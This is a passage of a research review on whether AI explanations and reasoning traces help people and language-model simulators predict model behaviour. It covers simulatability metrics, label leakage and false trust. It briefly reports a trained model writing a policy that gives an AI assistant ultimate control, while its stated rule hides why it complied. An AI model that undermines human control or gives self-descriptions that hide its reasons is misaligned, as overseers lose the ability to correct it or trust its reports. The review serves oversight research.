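Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They used traces by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on easy school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

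Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace with a marked target sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of the questions.

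Participants' scientific training, education, experience with AI and expected performance made no significant difference to their scores, but the model did. Their overall score was 29%, but they scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

One question was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model could do without it because the distance was still in the original problem.

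Readers who chose the sentence with the distance found a reasonable source for the number, but not the sentence whose deletion mattered. The test therefore shows that people are poor at predicting what deletions do to a trace. People might still be able to use the trace to predict the model's answer to another question, but Levy and colleagues did not test this.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people how easy it was to follow four types of explanation for questions about when events happened: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts. Twenty-five people rated each type.

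Participants rated whether they could follow every step without confusion, giving the raw traces 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. They also found the raw traces the most mentally demanding and frustrating. Yet three of the four smaller models tested were most accurate when trained on the raw traces. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), by the same researchers, reports the same order of ratings.

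Summarising can't add information, so the higher ratings must come from the presentation. The ratings don't show whether people can use more of the information in a summary. Participants rated how well they could anticipate the next steps, but Bhambri and colleagues did not ask them to make any predictions. Given what Hase and Bansal found about ratings, these results are better evidence about effort than about usable information.

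### Length, complexity and reading time

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment that separates some of the features that make an explanation hard to use. Participants were given made-up rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so they had to rely on the rules rather than prior knowledge.

A participant might have to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right after one condition changed. The researchers varied the number and length of the lines, how often conditions repeated, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A concept is a combination of conditions that the rules can define once and refer to by name.

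New concepts slowed people most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the response time, compared with about 1 second for an extra line. Going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added about 10. Repeating conditions had no significant effect.

Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions wherever it was needed instead of defining it separately. This is surprising, since breaking reasoning into named parts seems likely to make it easier to follow. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

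None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. An overseer with a deadline can't do that, so harder explanations could lead to more mistakes. The results also come from fairly capable readers. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 remained in the analysis, and most of the others had failed the practice questions.

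Participants made more mistakes, and usually took longer, when they had to say whether a changed condition would alter the result than when they answered other types of question. A small gain on a counterfactual test may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the question.

In three experiments with ordinary text in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), people also took longer to respond when the text was longer. They responded faster when the model was more confident in the target class, but this effect was significant in only two of the experiments.

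*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that long, unstructured traces burden readers, who have to organise the information while judging whether it is right. It proposes giving each step all the context needed to check it. This fits the result on spelled-out conditions, but repeating the context makes the text longer. The paper bases its case for the format on theories of mental effort, so the format still needs to be tested by comparing readers' accuracy.

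Participants in the study by Levy and colleagues spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and answers that took longer were no more accurate. But people probably spend longer on questions they find difficult, which could hide a benefit from the extra time. To measure that benefit, a researcher would have to assign reading times at random.

### Misplaced confidence

An explanation can make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this with difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some science but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

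Here, people predicted whether the model's answer was right, rather than what it would answer. Twenty-five people saw each type of explanation. The figures are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
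| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and arguments for the answer persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the arguments than for the traces. With an argument for the answer, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones than they did with no explanation. With a full trace, they accepted more right answers but almost exactly the same number of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation (47.3%, compared with 41.9% with a full trace).

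In this sample, arguments for and against were the only type of explanation that both increased acceptance of right answers and clearly reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But each group gave only about 200 judgements, so the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points. The 6.6-point gain in accuracy over no explanation could be due to chance.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

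The effect of a trace also seemed to depend on what the reader knew. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 47% without an explanation and 59% with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80% without an explanation and 64% with a trace. These groups are small, but a trace could plausibly help someone who has no other information and distract someone who already knows the answer.

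Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied the opposite mistake, where readers see errors that aren't there. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and inserted one error into some of the solutions. Fifty participants then tried to find the errors.

With an ordinary step-by-step trace, participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that splits the problem into smaller ones, they located 90.5% of the errors but wrongly reported one in 20.8% of the correct traces. More participants chose this format than any other as the best for locating errors. With a format that states a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the correct traces.

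Lim and colleagues' results give limited support to their conclusion that people prefer formats that serve them less well. The plan format won the overall vote by only 13 to 11 over the ordinary trace. Participants rated the ordinary trace the easiest to understand, and they also used it best. In the error test, each person judged only one problem per format, so the gap in false alarms comes from a handful of responses. The inserted errors were also in different problems for different formats, which makes the rates harder to compare.

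### What a zero gain leaves open

Extra conditions can help to show whether a zero gain comes from an empty explanation, untrained readers or too little time:

| Extra condition | What a gain here would suggest |
|---|---|
| People read an accurate statement of a rule that the researchers built into the model | The readers and the time limit are adequate, so the original explanations are probably at fault |
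| People first practise on other explained cases and learn the right answers | The readers needed training |
| People get more reading time by random assignment | The original time was too short |
| A trained predictor reads the original explanations | The explanations contain relevant information that these people did not use |

The husky and wolf scenario comes close to the first condition, because Colin and colleagues knew in advance that the classifier relied on the background. Some heat maps helped people there, so the failure on foxes can't mean that people can't use heat maps at all.

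Practice with feedback teaches people about the model whether or not they see explanations, so the trained readers need a comparison group that gets the same practice without explanations. At least one group should get both training and extra time, because each may help only when combined with the other. A trained reader may still need ten minutes to read a long trace, and without training, a reader may not know what to look for even with that much time.

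A measured effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. Suppose the content of an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points, but the distraction of reading it lowers accuracy by 5. Researchers could detect this by giving another group explanations that belong to different inputs. If that group scored 5 points below people who saw no explanation, the content of the real explanations must have helped. The uninformative heat maps used by Colin and colleagues serve a similar purpose, and people who saw them scored about 5% below the baseline in two of the three scenarios.

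A gain in any of these groups shows that the explanation contained something relevant, provided the comparison is fair and the gain is too large to be due to chance. If none of the groups improves, the explanation could still contain information that some other reader could use.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, a study needs about 1,400 independent responses with explanations and as many without. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each result in their table, but their test was more sensitive because it compared the same people on the same inputs. Testing whether training increases the gain from explanations by 5 points takes about 2,800 responses in each of four groups. Human studies are hard to scale, so researchers increasingly use language models as the readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models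 can bypass the explanations.

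## How well do language models stand in for human overseers?

When a language model replaces a person as the simulator, the results apply to people only if the same explanations help both. The simulator might predict the explained model's answers well because it can solve the task itself, or because it tends to make the same mistakes. In either case, its accuracy is weak evidence about the explanation.

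### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues, who devised the pork-belly question, scored explanations by how well they settled such follow-up questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote several questions that each explanation seemed likely to settle. A simulator, either a person or a language model, then inferred how the explained model would answer each question or marked it as one the explanation didn't settle.

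*Precision* is the share of settled questions on which the inference matches the model's actual answer. If an explanation settles six of ten questions and the model answers four of those six as expected, precision is 67%. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the settled questions. An explanation that humans do not eat meat is more general than one that Muslims do not eat pork, because it settles more varied questions. Precision and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048.

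On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Precision was similar whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer.

Precision has no baseline, so it doesn't show how much the explanation helped. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. A reader who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers would therefore match about 76% of the models' answers to similar questions, close to the average precision of 80%.

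The explanations affected the inferences. In one check, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

### Do simulators agree with people?

Chen and colleagues also compared the inferences of people and language models directly. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Besides StrategyQA, they used Stanford Human Preference, a dataset where the task is to pick which response to a post people preferred.

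| Dataset | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another. But people often disagreed, especially on the Stanford Human Preference dataset, so matching their level of agreement there was not difficult.

Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the simulator on Stanford Human Preference, where precision was about 92% for GPT-4's own explanations and 86% for GPT-3.5's. Part of GPT-4's advantage could come from using the same model as both explainer and simulator, because a simulator that ignored the explanation and picked the response it preferred would often match another copy of itself.

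The simulators' task was also narrower than ordinary prediction. Chen and colleagues told them to judge which answer followed from the explanation, and to use common knowledge only for what the explanation left out. A real overseer may disbelieve the explanation and predict a different answer. So GPT-4 could draw the same conclusions from explanations as people do, but differ in which explanations it believes.

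A simulator can agree closely with a person on answers but gain a different amount of accuracy from explanations. Suppose the two give the same answer to 90% of questions, both with and without explanations. Their accuracies can differ by up to 10 percentage points in each condition, so their gains can differ by up to 20 points. In the T5 study by Hase and colleagues, the simulator's gains on individual cases correlated only weakly with people's.

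### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation adds to a simulator's accuracy, relative to how much it could have added. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, their Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has an NSG of 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. One that raises it from 70% to 76% has an NSG of 0.06/0.30 = 0.20. The gain is 6 points each time, but a simulator that starts at 80% has less room to improve.

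NSG is also the share of the simulator's errors that the explanation removes. If the simulator's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, its errors fall from 20 in 100 to 14, a 30% reduction. An NSG of 1 means the explanation removes every error, 0 means the number of errors stays the same, and a negative value means the number of errors rises.

Normalising the accuracy gain can change how two models rank. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, but Flash had the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because simulators already predicted Flash better without explanations. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

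### What simulators gained from models' own explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets describe people by a list of features, and the model predicts something about each person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

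For the six datasets about people, each follow-up question was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues avoided invented changes because these can produce medically inconsistent patients or test knowledge unrelated to the explanation. They collected 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

Five language models served as simulators. Each saw the original case, the explained model's answer and the new case, and predicted the answer to the new case with and without the explanation.

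Including the original answer in the baseline affects how models rank. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, had the lowest NSG of all 18 models. But when Mayne and colleagues used a baseline in which simulators saw only the new case, Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family. The model gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer makes the others much easier to predict, whatever the explanation.

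With the standard baseline, explanations improved the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG, the share of the simulators' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It varied more between datasets, from an average of 6.0% on Moral Machines to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. On Moral Machines, Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased the number of errors by about 30% (an NSG of −30.4%).

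An NSG of 100% may be impossible, because some models give different answers when asked the same question again. To estimate the highest possible score, Mayne and colleagues considered a predictor that always predicts a model's most likely answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores for these models were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the gap between their scores and 100%.

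All five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their count doesn't require the simulators to have been right beforehand, so it probably includes some cases the simulators would have got wrong anyway.

In the breast cancer dataset, such failures were 1.83 times as likely when the new case differed in whether the patient had radiation therapy. In the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference, so Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the models were hiding social bias.

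### How much depends on the model explaining itself?

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help simulators, even one that reveals nothing about the model that gave the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude also mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a new record with a longer time at the company and more education. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

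On average, the difference was much smaller. Models' own explanations had an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across families, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The gap supports the claim that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the gain came from information that an outsider could also provide.

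Part of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A person who already expected the answer to stay the same would make fewer of these errors, so the explanation could help that person less than it helped the simulators.

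The five simulators ranked the 18 models in a broadly similar order, although some simulators gained more from explanations than others. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of simulator. But all five simulators were language models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way.

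### When training changes the model's behaviour

NSG can change even if the explanations do not, because the baseline depends on how predictable the model is. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make its stated rules for handling requests consistent with its responses. They changed either the rules to fit the responses (*explanation training*) or the responses to fit the rules (*behaviour training*).

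Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the simulator, predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Explanation training raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. Behaviour training lowered it to −0.29, but also cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%.

Pres and colleagues say the score is low because behaviour training mainly changed the model's responses and did not improve its description of itself. This explains why NSG did not rise, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably is easier to predict without its rules.

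Suppose that behaviour training reduced the simulator's error rate from 30% to 20% without the rules, and from 32.7% to 25.8% with them. These made-up rates would produce the reported fall in NSG from −0.09 to −0.29. The simulator would predict better in both conditions, but NSG would fall because the improvement was smaller with the rules. Readers need both accuracies as well as the NSG to distinguish this from a real decline in the explanations.

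The problem is greatest when the baseline is almost perfect. If accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, NSG is −0.5, although the simulator makes only one more error in 100. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG becomes noisier as the room for improvement shrinks.

The Self-CTRL results also show that one language model can't always stand in for another. During behaviour training, Llama judged whether the model's responses followed the rules. Gemini then wrote new requests that the model should refuse under Gemini's interpretation of the rules. After behaviour training, the model refused only 62% of them, compared with 36% before any training and 92% after explanation training. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, so different models could interpret them differently. People might interpret them differently again.

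An explanation can have a high NSG without giving the model's reasons. In one test, a user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. After explanation training, the model's rule for requests about human control over AI prohibited only unrelated things, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems. The model wrote the policy. An overseer could predict this from the rule, but wouldn't learn why the model complied.

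### Which types of explanation help a simulator?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several types of explanation using the same questions. They gave three small language models short Wikipedia passages and asked a question about each, then a follow-up question about the same passage, which didn't always contain the answer. GPT-5-mini, the simulator, had to predict each model's answer to the follow-up, including whether the model would decline to answer.

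For some explanations, Hong and Roth altered parts of the passage to find which sentences or words most influenced the answer. They put these into a fixed template or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as a more fluent sentence. The table shows the gain in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
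|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Making the text more fluent did not make it more useful. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as a second simulator for Llama's explanations, step-by-step reasoning again gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, and the rewritten text added only 0.6 points. More evidence helped when it came in whole sentences. With the sentence template, using three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

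Some of these gains probably came from facts about the passage rather than information about the model. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted that the model would give a date. With the step-by-step reasoning, which included this mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch from the passage alone.

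Hong and Roth tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to other models. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped explanations, although the share specific to the model was larger in Hong and Roth's test.

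The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not hold for other tasks. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations in the final response had a higher NSG than the reasoning traces, which were 5.4 times as long. Long traces may be harder to use, but the follow-up questions were different too. A trace that covers many facts from a passage can help with another question about that passage, while a prediction about a slightly different patient may depend more on a clear statement of which features mattered.

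### Simulators that solve the task themselves

NSG and the gains Hong and Roth report compare the simulator's accuracy with and without explanations, whereas precision measures only its accuracy with them. Work on ConSim, an automated test that Poché and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows the danger of looking at accuracy alone most clearly. ConSim evaluates explanations that describe a text classifier by *concepts*. Researchers find these concepts by breaking the classifier's internal activations into components and describing each one, for example by the words that activate it most.

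In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the simulator first receives the classification task and its possible classes. It may then see 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and an explanation. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The texts are sampled so that the classifier is right on half of them.

In the original study, some methods for finding concepts consistently scored higher than others. A team that again included Poché replicated the study in September 2026 with different classifiers and simulators, and found a broadly similar ranking of the methods. They also extended the study to highlighted words and written rationales.

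The replication found that simulators could score well without explanations. Given only the task description and the class names, and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, they matched more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets.

The balanced sample makes this surprising. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 100 texts right and 50 wrong. A simulator that always gives the correct class matches the 50 right outputs and none of the wrong ones, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, it must match 70 outputs. At most 50 of these can be right, so the simulator must make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 20 of the 50 texts the classifier gets wrong, or 40%.

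Simulators and classifiers may share mistakes because some texts are misleading. In one dataset, the task is to identify a person's occupation from a short biography. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about treating patients in a clinic, a simulator and a classifier might both choose "physician". Errors in the dataset's labels would have the same effect, because the simulator and the classifier could both answer correctly but be marked wrong.

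Balancing limits a perfect solver to 50%, but a simulator that tends to make the same mistakes as the explained model still has an advantage. Hase and Bansal also used balancing in their human study.

### Explanations that change few predictions

Explanations made little difference to the simulators in the replication. Concept explanations generally raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators, but written rationales did not reliably help any of them. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every type of explanation. Predictions under any two versions of the instructions, with or without explanations, matched 77% to 90% of the time.

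On IMDB film reviews, the simulators clearly solved the task instead of predicting the classifier's outputs. With only the task description, all four labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. They matched the classifier only about half the time, as expected from a simulator that judges almost every review correctly.

Very different explanations could also get the same score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The first list seems much more informative, but both methods had an average score of 0.712.

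Instructing simulators to copy the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with similar labels, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators had more difficulty without explanations.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* proposes that simulators mainly rely on what they already know about the task. This fits the results, but the explanations may also have told the simulators little they didn't already know. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show the simulators ignored the explanations.

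A small gain for a simulator does not imply a small gain for people. In Colin and colleagues' study, heat maps helped non-experts predict how a classifier would label leaves, but a simulator that could already identify the leaves might have gained much less. The replication used only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make more use of the explanations.

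### Hiding the class names

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to try to stop simulators from solving the task. Without examples or explanations, a simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography can only guess which label to give.

This creates a new way for an explanation to score well. To demonstrate it, the researchers invented an explanation that only names the classifier's output, giving the concept as "surgeon" when the output is "surgeon". Such an explanation reveals nothing about how the classifier works, and it changed the average score by only 0.002 when class names were visible.

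When class names are hidden, the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to solving the task itself. The explanation scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method for finding concepts.

This is a form of label leakage. The explanation reveals the code that the simulator needs to express an answer it can work out from the text, though it doesn't reveal the output for any of the new texts. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fix this, because words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" also show which class is which. Part of the score for real concept explanations may therefore come from the same effect.

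### Controls for automated tests

The replication recommends several controls. The table compares them with what Mayne and colleagues did.

| Recommended control | Purpose | Study by Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Include more of the explained model's errors | Focus on behaviour specific to the model | Balanced the correct labels, not the model's errors |
| Include an explanation that only reveals the labels | Detect leakage | Kept the labels visible and tested other models' explanations |
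| Use several simulators and report each one | Show whether results depend on the simulator | Used five and reported separate results |
| Use enough samples and report effect sizes | Separate real gains from chance | Used 7,000 pairs and reported confidence intervals |
| Use new or difficult tasks | Limit the use of prior knowledge | Used well-known public datasets |

NSG doesn't credit an explanation for what the simulator could predict without it. If a simulator scores 0.7 both with the class names alone and with an explanation added, the NSG is zero. But NSG can't distinguish a useless explanation from a useful one that the simulator ignored.

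The formula also does not protect against leakage. If Mayne and colleagues had hidden the answer labels, an explanation that revealed them would have improved accuracy and so received a high NSG. Their study avoids this problem because the simulators already knew what the labels meant and had to predict the answer to a different case. As a further check, the swapped explanations show how much of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a model that knows only the case and the answer.

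None of these controls shows whether people would gain as much from explanations as the simulators do. To find out, researchers could give people and simulators the same random sample of cases, with and without explanations, and compare their gains. Testing several types of explanation would also show whether a simulator can identify the types that help people most, even if it gets the size of the gains wrong.

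## Does a stronger overseer gain more from the same explanation?

A stronger overseer can follow explanations that a weaker one can't, but it can also work out more without them. So whether it gains more from an explanation depends on what it already knew.

Suppose V is the weaker overseer's set of prediction rules, and U is a larger set that includes all of V. As Xu and colleagues prove, the best loss under U is never higher than the best loss under V, with or without something to read. Suppose also that neither overseer has any prior evidence, and that V contains every constant prediction, meaning every rule that gives the same probabilities whatever the overseer reads. Both overseers then do best at the start by stating the true frequencies of the answers, which gives each a loss of H(Y). Since their baselines are equal, the difference between their gains from reading X is

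I_U(X→Y) − I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|X) − H_U(Y|X) ≥ 0.

So with no prior evidence, the stronger overseer always gains at least as much.

Without the condition about constant predictions, a weaker overseer can gain more than a stronger one from the same explanation. Suppose an overseer can only give heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. On a fair coin, its average loss is 1.74 bits. A truthful report of the result reduces this to 0.15 bits, a gain of 1.59 bits. An overseer that can state any probability goes from 1 bit to 0, so it gains only 1 bit from the same report. The restricted overseer gains more because it started with a higher loss, since it could not give heads a probability of 0.5.

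### When the overseer already has the question

An overseer who has seen the question Q can often predict something about Y from Q alone, so the usable information in an explanation E is the conditional V-information, H_V(Y|Q) − H_V(Y|Q,E). Moving from V to U can lower both losses. The usable information grows if the loss with the explanation falls more than the loss without it, and shrinks if it falls less.

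For example, suppose a model looks at chess positions and says whether White can force checkmate in three moves. It is always right, and the answer is yes for half of the positions. Its explanation lists either the winning moves or the defence that saves Black. Three overseers try to predict its answer:

| Overseer | Loss from the position alone | Loss with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
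| Novice, who can't read chess notation | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Club player, who can check the moves but not find them | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Grandmaster, who finds the moves unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss with the explanation never rises from one row to the next, but the gain rises and then falls. The novice gains nothing because it can't use the explanation, and the grandmaster gains nothing because it doesn't need it.

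The same pattern appears in the example with two coins, where the explanation states whether they differ. Logistic regression on the raw bits, like the club player, gains 1 bit from the explanation. If it also receives the product of the two bits, it can compute the exclusive-or itself, so it gains nothing. An overseer limited to constant predictions also gains nothing. If none of these overseers had seen the coins, both versions of logistic regression would gain 1 bit and the constant predictor would gain 0, as the inequality requires.

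### Two judges and seven kinds of question

In a January 2026 study, Hong and Roth compared a weaker overseer, GPT-3.5-turbo, with a stronger one, GPT-4.1. They collected answers to StrategyQA questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, along with either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer. Each overseer then predicted how each model would answer a changed version of the question, with and without seeing the explanation.

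There were seven kinds of changed question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one set freely, and the other four kinds followed set recipes:

- *Presupposition flip* changes an assumption. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about what would happen if France had a president instead.
- *Lexical substitution* replaces the key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
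- *Scalar adjustment* makes a quantity word stronger or weaker, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds".
- *Contextualisation* adds one or two relevant facts to the question.

The weaker judge's accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 31.5 with justifications. The stronger judge's accuracy rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively. Hong and Roth conclude that the stronger judge already predicted reasonably well without explanations and had little room to improve.

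### A better baseline or poorer use?

The judges could decline to predict an answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. Their detailed results let us separate how often a judge answered from how often it was right. The table gives averages over the seven kinds of question for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

| | Weaker judge, without → with | Stronger judge, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 52% → 85% | 64% → 81% |
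| Accuracy on those questions | 84% → 86% | 84% → 86% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 44% → 74% | 54% → 70% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the judges answering more questions. The gains are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the judges would have been right if forced to guess. The weaker judge's baseline of 44% is below the 50% expected from coin flips. If each declined question counted as half right, as a coin flip would on average, the weaker judge's gain would fall from 30 points to about 13, and the stronger judge's from 16 to about 7.

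The reason the two judges' gains differ also depends on the type of question. On contextualised questions, the weaker judge went from 60% to 82%, and the stronger one from 82% to 83%. The stronger judge gained less because it started higher, and the two ended up almost level.

A difference in baselines can't explain the results on lexical substitution, where the two judges had similar baselines. With the explanation, the weaker judge went from 38% to 71% and the stronger one only from 35% to 50%. (The weaker judge's answer rate and its accuracy when answering imply a final score of 66% instead of 71%, but the gap is still large.) The stronger judge still declined 43% of these questions with the explanation, compared with 20% for the weaker judge, though it was right slightly more often when it did answer.

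The stronger judge may have been more cautious about inferring an answer about a sports car from an explanation about a car. If so, its score was low partly because the scoring rule counts caution as error. But it didn't ignore the explanations. Hong and Roth also measured how often the judges repeated the explained model's original answer. On the changed questions that GPT-4 wrote, when GPT-4's original answer was wrong, its justifications made the weaker judge repeat that answer 30.4 points less often and the stronger judge 29.5 points less often.

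The theory gives a way to check whether a better baseline can explain a stronger overseer's smaller gain. If the stronger overseer can use every rule the weaker one can, its best loss with the explanation can't be higher than the weaker one's. If a supposedly stronger overseer does worse with the explanation, it either missed something it could have used or lacks a rule the weaker one has. The check needs log losses, or at least forced guesses, and Hong and Roth's judges provided neither.

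### What people gained

Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions. Most used language models frequently but knew little about research on explaining them. Hong and Roth scored 100 predictions for each kind of change.

| Kind of changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
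| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualisation | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of 2 points could be due to chance. If the two sets of 700 predictions were independent samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence for Hong and Roth's claim that explanations improved people's accuracy. Confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

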